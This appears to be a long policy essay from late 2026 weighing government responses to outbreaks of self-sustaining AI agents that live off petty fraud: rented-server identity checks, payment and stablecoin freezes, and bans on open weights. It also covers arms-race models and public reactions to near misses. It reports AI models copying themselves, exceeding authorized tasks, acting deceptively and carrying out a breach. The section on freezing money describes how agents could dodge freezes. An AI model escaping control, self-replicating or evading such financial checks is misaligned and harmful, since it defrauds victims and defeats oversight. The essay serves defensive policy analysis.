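The records might be more useful than the checks. If investigators traced one fraudulent charge to an agent on a rented server, the host could look up the wallet that paid for the server and find every other account the same wallet had funded.

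The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies and similar businesses, asked the department to withdraw the proposal. Its best argument was that the rule could cover blogging sites, because it applied to services on which customers could run software that was "not predefined". A host also can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so Americans would lose some privacy too.

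The department estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, while the coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each review. For a host with 50,000 foreign customers, the total would be about $2 million at the department's rate and $25 million to $225 million at the banks'. A bank presumably examines a corporate client much more thoroughly than a host would examine someone renting a small server, so the banks' figures are a poor guide to what hosts would spend. Still, most of the coalition's members are small or medium-sized, and even the lower cost might hurt them.

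The coalition also quoted a presidential advisory committee, which concluded in 2023 that such checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers. The committee is made up of telecommunications and technology executives, so it was hardly neutral, but its conclusion is plausible because attackers can buy stolen identities.

Allison and Triolo thought these complaints were unlikely to derail the rule, and officials were aiming for a final version by the end of 2024. The department does not appear to have issued one. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training. But that March, a presidential notice on govinfo continued the national emergency over cyberattacks and still listed Trump's own 2021 order among the measures in force. Officials therefore have a draft and an order to support it, a great advantage after a shock by Kingdon's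 account.

### Foreign hosts, hijacked machines and Chinese companies

The proposed rule would not cover an independent foreign host with its servers abroad. The United States can sanction such a company, but the company may move its infrastructure. In July 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Aeza, a Russian hosting company that served ransomware gangs. Aeza then moved infrastructure to a British front company, which the Treasury sanctioned in November.

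Agents on hijacked machines don't need an account with a hosting company, so hosts' identity checks would not affect them. Guan and colleagues similarly note that AI companies' safety controls could not stop the Toronto worm, because it ran on an open-weight model. Defenders would have to find and clean the infected machines. They might have some time to do so, since the worm took about five days to reach half of its test network, much longer than Slammer took to spread across the internet.

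In November 2026 the Commerce Department adopted a much stronger control on rented computing, but it would barely affect an outbreak. The department had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally import the best American chips could therefore rent them in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to close this route.

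Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of a measure called total processing performance. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is:

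12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

An agent that rented a single chip under a stolen American name would fall far short of this, and the rule would not apply to it anyway.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department a more general power to regulate remote use of American technology directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The Senate had not voted by late July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) appeared. But the bill covers access by a "foreign person", and an AI agent acting on nobody's behalf may not count as one.

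### Freezing an agent's money

Banks ask for a legal identity, so Qu and colleagues expect self-sustaining agents to rely on cryptocurrency, which anyone with the right secret key can spend. The most practical kind is a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer promises to exchange it for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar.

An AI agent can pay for online services without opening an account by using x402, a payment system that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025. The service replies to the agent's request with a price, the agent's wallet signs a transfer, and the service delivers once it has confirmed the payment. Some companies that sell access to AI models already accept cryptocurrency, and so do some hosting companies.

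An agent that holds stablecoins risks having the issuer freeze them. Tether and Circle, the two largest issuers, can add a wallet's address to a blocked list, which stops the tokens there from moving. AMLBot, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that Tether froze about $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2025 and Circle about $109 million. The GENIUS Act, a US law passed in July 2025 and due to take effect by January 2027, will require issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. Exchanges, which swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, can also lock customers' accounts.

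Agents could avoid some freezes. Tether froze wallets in two publicly visible steps, and AMLBot estimated in 2025 that owners had moved about $78 million between the first and the second. A program that watched for the first step could react faster than a person. An agent could also hold bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer to freeze them, or spread its savings over hundreds of wallets, since a new wallet costs nothing. But it would usually need an exchange or another company to turn the proceeds of card fraud into cryptocurrency, and that conversion is probably the best place to stop it.

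American prosecutors could take an agent's money without knowing who launched the agent, because they can bring a civil case against the proceeds of a fraud without charging anyone. Qu and colleagues suggest going further and attaching legal duties to an agent's funds, while still holding liable anyone who materially helped deploy the agent or profited from it. They also consider letting people sue an agent as a legal person, but warn that its makers might use this to avoid liability themselves.

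### What happened when the US put sanctions on software

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where money came from. Many users deposit the same fixed amount, and each keeps a secret code that later lets them withdraw that amount to a new wallet. Outsiders cannot easily match the withdrawal to the deposit. In 2020 its developers gave up their ability to change or stop the core programs, so they could not have obeyed a court order to shut them down.

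The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. It said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including $455 million stolen by the North Korean group Lazarus. The $7 billion seems to have been the total that passed through the service. The research company Elliptic traced about $1.5 billion of it to crime.

American companies obeyed the sanctions at once. Circle froze the stablecoins held in the listed addresses, and the software site GitHub took down the code. But the programs kept running, and somebody used them to send small amounts of ether to celebrities, who could not refuse the money and so technically received funds from a sanctioned source. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found an immediate and lasting drop in use, although some people kept depositing money (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, *Regulating Decentralized Systems*,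 2024).

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury over its sanctions on the service, and Coinbase paid for the case. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for the users in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The emergency powers law behind the sanctions let the government block "property" in which a foreigner had an interest. The judges held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property, because no one could own them or keep others from using them, and left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

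An agent's wallet would be easier to sanction than the Tornado Cash programs, because the money in it is clearly property. But emergency sanctions also require a foreign interest in the property, which the government might be unable to show if nobody knew who launched the agent. Sanctions on the agent's own code would face the same objection as those on Tornado Cash. The Tornado Cash case suggests that pressure on the companies around a program can reduce its use a good deal, even when nobody can turn it off.

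A broader rule on payments would face organized opposition. In December 2020 the Treasury's financial crimes office proposed that banks and exchanges verify and report customers who dealt with wallets that people hold themselves, the kind an AI agent would hold. It withdrew the proposal in August 2024 after widespread objections from the cryptocurrency industry, according to Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets*. The Digital Chamber, an industry group, argued that the rule would burden users without clear benefits and claims a key role in its withdrawal.

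### Why nobody can recall open weights

A developer controls a model's weights until it publishes them. After that, anyone who downloads them has a complete copy that runs without contacting the developer. A government can order websites to stop offering the model, and a license can forbid certain uses, but neither disables the copies people have already downloaded.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once copies have spread. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the file had already spread too widely for removals to matter. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but the developer of an open-weight model could only stop distributing it.

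American law gives the government less power to cut off access to AI models than its treatment of Anthropic in June suggests. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a policy institute, explains that the Commerce Secretary sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to transfer Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreigner. The letter relied on rules about military intelligence, and it was unclear whether these covered people who only used the models online. Anthropic switched off access anyway. No company could have switched off access to an open-weight model already in circulation.

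The November rule also deleted the only export category written for model weights. That category had applied only to certain closed models, and export law generally exempts anything already published. A new ban on publishing weights might also face a free speech challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A court might treat weights differently, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read.

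The government has more power over foreign models. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit technology transactions that pose an unacceptable risk. The department used it in 2024 to ban the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States. Free downloads would be harder to police than sales, and an exemption for information in the emergency law behind the order might protect them.

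### What a national ban would leave available

In the autumn of 2026, companies on three continents published the weights of large models. Mistral, in Paris, released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web reported. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models.

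An American ban would stop Ergo and its successors but leave the strongest open-weight model available. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on one independent index on December 3. The Rundown AI reported that it also beat Ergo on two coding tests. A ban would give American businesses that wanted an open model even more reason to use a Chinese one. If Europe joined, the ban would also cover Mistral, but not Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops Kimi.

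China's government could restrict its companies, and it might if an outbreak reached Chinese hospitals. Companies may also stop publishing weights for commercial reasons. Alibaba, whose Qwen models copied themselves in Palisade's tests, launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights. So the supply of capable open models could shrink, but American legislators have little control over this.

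Moonshot tried a milder measure. It removed material on cyberattacks from the data it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%. The removal therefore canceled only about a sixth of the improvement:

(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) = about 17%

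The effect was probably small because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which nobody wants to remove. The method may work better for knowledge that is easier to isolate. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of small models, and the models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining on such text. But they could use the missing information if someone supplied it with a question, much as the Toronto worm used newly published security warnings.

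Limits on future releases could still weaken a later outbreak. If developers withheld the most capable hacking models, whoever launched the next agents would have to use older ones.

### How a broad definition caught security researchers

A cautionary example of badly defined controls comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export rules for weapons and sensitive technology. In December 2013 they added "intrusion software" to their control list, after reports that companies such as Italy's Hacking Team had sold spying tools to repressive governments.

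The definition covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's defenses, and then take data or change how a program runs. The controls applied to systems for creating, operating or delivering this software and to technology for developing it, but not to the software itself. The drafters had surveillance companies in mind, but the controls could also affect researchers, who often write a small program to prove that a flaw they have found is real. Explaining how that program works could count as exporting the technology.

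When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in May 2015, researchers and companies sent in more than 200 comments. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses to handle reports of flaws. Multinational companies would have had trouble discussing an attack with their own staff abroad. HP withdrew as a sponsor of a hacking contest in Japan that year because of legal uncertainty over the controls.

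The department abandoned the draft within months, and the United States asked the other countries to renegotiate. In December 2017 the countries exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Surveillance companies stayed in business in the meantime. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export license and did not revoke it until 2016, and companies in countries outside the arrangement, such as Israel's NSO Group, kept selling.

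A law against AI models "capable of hacking" or software "capable of copying itself" could repeat this mistake. Defenders also use models that can hack; Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyze the July breach. Ordinary backup programs copy themselves. A vague rule would make a company's lawyers hesitate but would not deter a self-sustaining agent.

Before passing a measure, legislators could check whether it is misdirected. They should ask how many of the agents already running would lose something within a week. A rule that affects none of them could only help with the next outbreak, so there is time to draft it better. They should also ask who would have to apply for permission. If the applicants would mostly be hospitals, researchers and security companies, the definition should be revised. Finally, they should guess how the agents would get around the rule and whether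 they could do so before it took effect. The November rule on chips would fail as a response to an outbreak, whatever its merits against Chinese companies.

### The three measures in the quiet outbreak

In the quiet outbreak, 5,000 agents each take $3,000 a month through petty fraud, for a total of $15 million. Suppose half of them run on hijacked devices and half on servers that cost $2 an hour, or $1,440 a month per server.

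If the United States and its allies imposed identity checks on existing accounts as well as new ones, perhaps 60% of the rented servers would belong to hosts that obeyed. If the checks caught two-thirds of the agents there:

2,500 × 0.6 × 2/3 = 1,000 agents

That is a fifth of the outbreak. Removing it would help if the population were stable, but if the agents could still double every three days, they would make up the loss in about one day.

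Controls on payments would affect all 5,000 agents, because they all live off the same kind of fraud. An agent on a rented server stops covering its costs once it loses more than:

1 − 1,440 ÷ 3,000 = 52% of its income

If banks and exchanges blocked 60% of the fraud, each agent would make only $1,200 a month, and victims' losses would fall to $6 million a month. The 2,500 agents on rented servers would then have to draw on their savings to pay the rent. An agent that had saved a month's profit, $1,560, could cover the shortfall for about six and a half months, so freezing savings matters as much as blocking income. Once these agents stopped, losses would fall to $3 million a month. The 2,500 agents on hijacked devices would keep running, because their computing costs them nothing.

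A ban on publishing weights would remove no agents, since each one already has access to a working copy.

The percentages are guesses. Blocking 60% of the fraud would be hard because many victims never notice a $30 charge, and agents that lost income might turn to other crimes. But the order of the measures would probably stay the same with different guesses, unless nearly all the agents used rented servers at well-run hosts.

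| Question | Rented computing | Payments | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls access? | Hosting companies | Banks, exchanges and stablecoin issuers | Developers before release, nobody afterward |
| What legal power exists in the US? | An executive order and an unfinished rule | Court seizures, sanctions and money laundering laws | Little over published American models, more over Chinese ones |
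| Who bears the cost? | Hosts and their customers | Banks, cryptocurrency companies and customers blocked by mistake | Developers and users of open models |
| Who would oppose it? | Hosts, privacy groups and some allies | The cryptocurrency industry, if rules went beyond fraud | Open-model developers, their customers and many researchers |
| What would the quiet outbreak lose? | About 1,000 agents | Eventually 2,500 agents and 80% of its income | Nothing |

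By effect on the quiet outbreak, payments come first, computing second and open weights last.

Payment controls are also the most politically feasible of the three, at least if officials stick to freezing stolen money and blocking fraud. Banks and stablecoin issuers already do both, courts have approved them, and they face little organized opposition. Checks on every self-held wallet would meet more resistance.

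Which measure would come second depends on whose model the agents run on. If a Chinese company made it, a ban on the model would come second, because it would be popular, cost few American companies much and let politicians name a culprit. Identity checks for buyers of computing power would come last, since officials have failed to finish them in more than five years and many ordinary businesses would notice them. If the agents ran on an American model such as Ergo, Amazon and other developers would fight a ban, and the identity checks might come before it.

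Governments can most easily pass measures that burden foreigners or a few companies, but effective measures usually have to inconvenience the people who share servers and payment systems with the agents. The easiest measures to pass may therefore not be the most effective. The broader ban on ransom payments has faced much the same difficulty.

### When a broad emergency measure might be worth it

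Governments may have good reason to act before anyone has a precise definition. If the number of agents doubled every three days, it would grow from 5,000 to 160,000 during 15 days of drafting. If each agent took $3,000 a month, together they would take $480 million a month.

Suppose that a government instead ordered hosts to suspend all new rentals of AI processors paid for in cryptocurrency, and that other countries did the same. Nearly all the customers affected would be innocent. But if this halved the agents' growth rate, so that they doubled every six days, then after 15 days there would be:

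5,000 × 2^(15 ÷ 6) = about 28,000

The order would have prevented about $395 million in monthly losses. That would justify a great deal of disruption to startups and researchers, and officials could narrow the order once they understood how the agents paid.

This argument only supports measures that slow the spread. A hasty ban on publishing weights would not slow it, so there would be little reason to accept a vaguely written ban. The argument also depends on the agents having no easy alternative. If they could spread just as fast through hijacked devices, the government would have shut out legitimate customers without slowing the agents. Banks face a similar choice on a smaller scale, since a filter that blocks more fraud also blocks more honest payments.

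The June order against Anthropic shows that an emergency measure can be broad but short, since the government lifted it once Anthropic had made the repair officials wanted. If an outbreak had no owner, nobody could make such a repair, so the government would have no obvious point at which to lift its emergency measures.

Emergencies can last for years. The government declared one over cyberattacks in April 2015 and continued it in March 2025. An order made during an outbreak should therefore expire within weeks unless officials can show that the number of agents is growing more slowly. They could show this only if someone was already counting the agents.

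## Whether an outbreak would bring restraint or a defensive AI buildup

Cutting off computers and money would only deal with agents that already exist. After an outbreak, governments and developers would also have to decide whether to keep building more capable models. People could cite the outbreak as a reason to slow down or to speed up, and by late 2026 both arguments had supporters in Washington and inside the AI companies.

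### The case for each

One argument for expecting restraint is that an outbreak would make racing look riskier. Before an outbreak, a developer in a hurry can treat loss of control as speculation. Afterwards, its directors, insurers, government and rivals would all have seen an example. American and Chinese officials who disagree on most issues could still agree that they don't want self-sustaining agents in their hospitals' computers, and a limit that bound both countries would not make either fall behind the other.

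One argument for a buildup is that agents that adapt their attacks could find weaknesses faster than human staff could repair them, so defenders would need AI at least as capable. A country that paused might also have to use older models to defend against a rival's agents. The Trump administration held a similar view before any of the summer's incidents became public. In June 2026 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) called for technology to be "deployed rapidly to defeat any and all threats".

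Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AI companies to argue for a defensive buildup. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a terrorist who uses AI to create a bioweapon. The companies might reply that they now had to rush ahead with better AI for pandemic defense. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that a smarter model would have noticed the trick.

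Yudkowsky and Soares qualify this with "maybe" and admit that it may be too cynical. They also think a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough politicians already wanted one. They cite the invasion of Iraq, which some American officials had favored before the September 11 attacks gave them an excuse. In this view, as in Kingdon's, the response depends mostly on who has a proposal ready. AI companies would have one ready after an outbreak, because frightened banks and hospitals would be looking for something to buy.

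### A race in which the size of the disaster doesn't matter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan (2026) argues that in some races, a more frightening disaster does not make people more cautious. Those who expect an outbreak to bring restraint assume that it does.

In his model, two rivals compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work humans can. Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

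Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of a working AGI, and S is the share of it that goes to the follower. π is the chance that the system is safe. D is the harm each side suffers if it isn't, and I is what the leader spends to deploy it. Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives the advantage of leading:

(1 − 2S)πV − I

D has disappeared because an AGI disaster would hurt the follower as much as the leader, so letting the rival go first gives no protection.

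Suppose that V is $20 trillion, D is $100 trillion for each side, I is $8 trillion and π is 80%, and that the winner takes everything, so S is zero. In trillions:

Leader: 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 8 = −12

Follower: 0 − 0.2 × 100 = −20

Both sides expect to lose, but the leader loses less, so each tries to deploy first. If D doubles, the payoffs become −32 for the leader and −40 for the other side, so leading is still better by 8.

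Rivals deploy at an expected loss when the prize falls within a range Tan calls the "suicide region". With these numbers, the range runs from $10 trillion, where leading starts to beat following, to $35 trillion, where the leader breaks even. Doubling D raises the upper end to $60 trillion. He concludes that a warning shot won't slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs.

### The assumptions behind the result

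Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each one matters. The payoffs are again in trillions of dollars.

| Change to the example | Leader | Follower | Better choice if the rival would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12 | −20 | Lead |
| The follower suffers half as much harm | −12 | −10 | Follow |
| The follower gets 40% of the prize | −18.4 | −13.6 | Follow |
| The leader alone owes an extra $60 trillion if the system is unsafe | −24 | −20 | Follow |
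| Each side thinks its rival's system has only a 70% chance of being safe | −12 | −30 | Lead |

The assumption that all developers would be harmed equally is reasonable for human extinction, but poor for the outbreaks considered here. If a company's own agents escaped, that company would face lawsuits and lose customers, some of whom might go to its competitors. The winner-takes-all assumption is also doubtful for ordinary AI products, since several companies sell leading models at once. It is more plausible for the first AGI, if that system could quickly give its owner a lasting military advantage.

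Tan's two remedies are the penalty and sharing the prize. Developers would have to deposit money before deployment and would lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. To align the leader's decision with the interests of both sides, the penalty would have to be 2D, or $200 trillion here. Tan admits that nobody could pay this, but a smaller penalty would still discourage some deployments, and the sums might be realistic for survivable disasters.

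The most worrying case is the last row, where each side believes it is the more careful one. D no longer cancels out there, and it gives both sides a reason to go faster. Leading is better by 18, and would be better by 28 if D doubled. An outbreak that convinced every developer that its competitors were reckless could therefore speed up the race.

Another reason to doubt that a warning shot would have no effect is that Tan models it as changing beliefs about D, but an outbreak would also give people evidence about π, the chance that a system is safe. In the original example, following becomes the better choice once π drops below 40%, because the prize is then too unlikely to be worth pursuing. Still, 5,000 agents committing petty fraud would probably not lower anyone's confidence that much.

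Tan also assumes that the rival will deploy. If both sides wait, each gets zero, which is much better than losing 12. A side that trusted its rival to wait would therefore wait too, and a larger D would strengthen that choice, because breaking the truce would mean losing 32 instead of 12. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in a RAND study that Tan discusses, similarly found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that they describe a choice made before the race begins, whereas in his model each side already expects the other to speed up.

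So the two models differ mainly in what each government expects the other to do. An outbreak that frightened both governments would do little by itself to produce restraint if each still expected the other to keep developing AI. Talks between the United States and China therefore matter even without an agreement, because they could change those expectations.

### Sputnik, Apollo and Soyuz

The standard example of a shock that sped up a race is the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. The satellite harmed nobody, but it showed that Soviet rockets could reach the United States. Within a year Congress had created NASA and voted large sums for science education, and the Pentagon had set up the research agency that later became DARPA.

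Critics of President Dwight Eisenhower warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Eisenhower thought the alarm was exaggerated, partly because he knew more about Soviet forces from spy flights than the public did. By late 1961 American intelligence had established that the United States was ahead, but the country had already greatly expanded its missile program.

Unlike Sputnik, which was a rival's success, an outbreak would be a failure. It would resemble Sputnik most closely if the agents ran on a Chinese model that turned out to be much better than Americans had believed.

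The space race also included two failures that are closer parallels to an outbreak. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Three months later a Soviet cosmonaut died when the parachute of Soyuz 1 failed. Each country stopped crewed flights for about a year and a half while engineers fixed its spacecraft, and both resumed in October 1968. That December NASA sent astronauts around the Moon earlier than planned, partly because it feared the Soviets would do so first.

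Both accidents led to caution without any agreement, but neither ended the race. The pauses also depended on engineers being able to find the fault. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers can't trace a model's bad behavior to its cause the way NASA traced the Apollo 1 fire. A developer that can't tell whether it has fixed a problem has no obvious time to resume work, so it may be tempted to resume early.

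### What developers did in 2026

AI developers showed some restraint after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI dropped the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

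The breach probably contributed to this decision, since OpenAI's agents had shown much the same faults in July. But even without a breach, a company would have a commercial reason to hold back a model that exceeds its instructions. The delay was also short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The other leading developers kept releasing models. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Google released its fourth model in seven weeks on November 18, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Chinese companies also released new models. No developer is known to have stopped training more capable models.

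Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on November 24 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the July breach supports this, since an unreleased research model carried out most of it. A company can also use an unreleased model to help build the next one, so releasing fewer models would not necessarily slow the race.

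This looks more like the pauses of 1967 than like a decision to stop. Companies will delay a model for weeks if they expect to fix the fault, but there is much less evidence that they would give up their competitive position.

### Sharing Mythos with defenders

Anthropic tried a compromise in April 2026. It judged Mythos too good at hacking to release, so it offered a version called Mythos Preview to a few dozen organizations to help them find and fix flaws in their own software. The program, Project Glasswing, included Microsoft, Google, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, but not OpenAI, according to Goldstein in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI—and Global Security*.

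Mythos was both a reason for caution and a defensive tool, so the program combined restraint with a buildup. But the program had limits. Anthropic said on April 7 that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws and that 99% of them were still unfixed. The partners were mostly large American companies, while much of the world's vulnerable software runs in places like small hospitals and water plants. Goldstein expected competitors to build similar models within months. By June Anthropic was selling Fable, so the defenders had a model of this kind to themselves for at most about two months.

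An outbreak would make such programs more attractive, but finding flaws is already easier than fixing them. Lucas Nelson, a security investor, told Goldstein that discovery was accelerating while "remediation still moves at human speed". A stronger model would not have stopped Conficker unless it could also install Microsoft's fix.

### What the Super Intelligence Force is for

President Trump named the Super Intelligence Force after his preferred term for AI. He announced that its purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" while protecting Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force's other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the government's personnel chief.

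The force still took up safety. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. The force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks that include "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and one of the leaders is to build a system for developers to report breaches and other problems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In November the force discussed getting critical industries to report AI-powered attacks too (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

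The first meeting did not address any new laws or rules. The force instead builds on a voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on September 29, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

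The force could be useful in an outbreak because it would already have contacts at the companies and perhaps a working reporting system. But it has shown no sign of wanting to slow development, and it would find a slowdown hard to recommend because it has been told to keep the country in the lead.

### Whether both could happen at once

Government policy already combined restraint with a defensive AI buildup before the July breach. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) saw a more cautious attitude in two presidential directives from early June, though both also aimed to speed up the adoption of advanced AI. On July 15, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, the administration announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share information about flaws that AI had found, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity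 Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published in November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the Super Intelligence Force to start a national "grand challenge" to shorten the time between discovering a serious flaw and protecting against it. They also asked for security standards for the defensive agents, including limits on their access and constant monitoring, because such agents can exceed their instructions. They wrote that the two priorities "must advance together", and that some banks already can't tell whether an agent in a customer's account is working for the customer or is a "rogue actor".

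The Welchia worm shows why defensive agents would need limits. Somebody released it in August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm appeared, to break into computers, delete Blaster and install Microsoft's fix. Its traffic overloaded networks, disrupting Air Canada's check-in and a large US Navy network. The defensive agents Jack Clark calls "white blood cells" could cause similar disruption on a larger scale. The FBI has since used a more careful method, getting court warrants to delete malware remotely from particular sets of hijacked machines.

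The senators' restraint applies to how people use agents, though, not to how capable the next model may be. Limits on capability growth, like those in the SAFE AI Act, conflict with a buildup only if defenders need models that don't exist yet, and defenders may not need them. Hugging Face analyzed the July attack with an open-weight model, and the delay in Project Glasswing was in repairing flaws rather than finding them. A government could pay for wider use of current models in defense while holding back new ones.

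The defensive buildup would probably start before any restraint. A hospital network could buy defensive AI within days of an outbreak, while a limit on new models would take months of debate, and the companies selling defensive AI would have more money to lobby against it.

A limit would also work only for a while unless China joined it. Agents in an outbreak would most likely run on open weights, which are some months behind the best closed models, so defenders with access to closed models would start with an advantage. If American developers paused and Chinese developers kept publishing better weights, defenders would lose that advantage over new agents within months.

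## Whether small outbreaks would dull or sharpen public alarm

Politicians will find it easier to slow AI development if voters are worried about rogue agents. So if the first outbreaks are small, it matters a lot whether they make people more or less worried.

### The inoculation argument

According to the inoculation argument, small outbreaks would protect people against alarm much as a vaccine protects them against a disease. Agents would escape on a small scale, defenders would contain them, and people would conclude that defenders could contain any outbreak. Warnings about a much larger outbreak would then no longer alarm them, even if the warnings were correct.

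The first premise only requires that defenders appear to succeed. Conficker, for example, was still on nearly a million machines long after it had left the news. But an outbreak can't reassure people who never noticed it, so the quiet outbreak, with its scattered $30 frauds, might have no effect on public alarm.

The second premise describes a mistake, though a tempting one. Suppose someone is evenly split between two views. On one, defenders can contain any outbreak. On the other, they can contain 90% of small outbreaks but no large ones. Five small outbreaks then occur, and defenders contain them all. The first view predicted this with certainty, and the second gave it a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. The person's confidence in the first view should rise from 50% to:

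1 ÷ (1 + 0.59) = about 63%

The change is modest because, on both views, defenders usually win against small outbreaks. Success against small outbreaks is therefore far too little evidence to be nearly certain that large ones can be contained.

*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* provides some support for the third premise. It reports that warnings can work less well on people who have already taken a risk safely, for example by downloading copyrighted music without getting caught. An early warning may also lose its effect as safe experiences accumulate. People who use AI agents every day without trouble are already having such experiences, with or without an outbreak.

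The opposing view is that repeated incidents make an abstract danger credible. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that many researchers expect stricter and more expensive measures to become politically feasible only after harmful incidents or near misses. Before July 2026, a skeptic could dismiss AI agents attacking a company on their own as science fiction. The research suggesting that policy windows open as experience of a problem accumulates also favors this view.

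Both views could be partly right, since a small outbreak would teach people that agents can escape and also that an escape is survivable.

### Experiments on near misses

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. Since the 2000s, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have studied how people react to near misses, often with Matthew Cronin of George Mason University.

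Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organizations fail to learn from near misses because managers count them as successes. In one experiment, participants who read that luck had saved a spacecraft mission rated its manager about as highly as those who read that the mission had gone smoothly.

In another experiment, participants controlling a simulated Mars rover decided whether to drive on when a severe sandstorm was likely. A storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. According to the materials Dillon and Tinsley published with the study, two groups saw the same failure data, but only one read an extra paragraph about near misses. The researchers reported in a 2011 Harvard Business Review article that about 75% of the near-miss group drove on, compared with 13% of the other group. The effect is large, but participants had nothing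 to lose if the simulated rover broke down.

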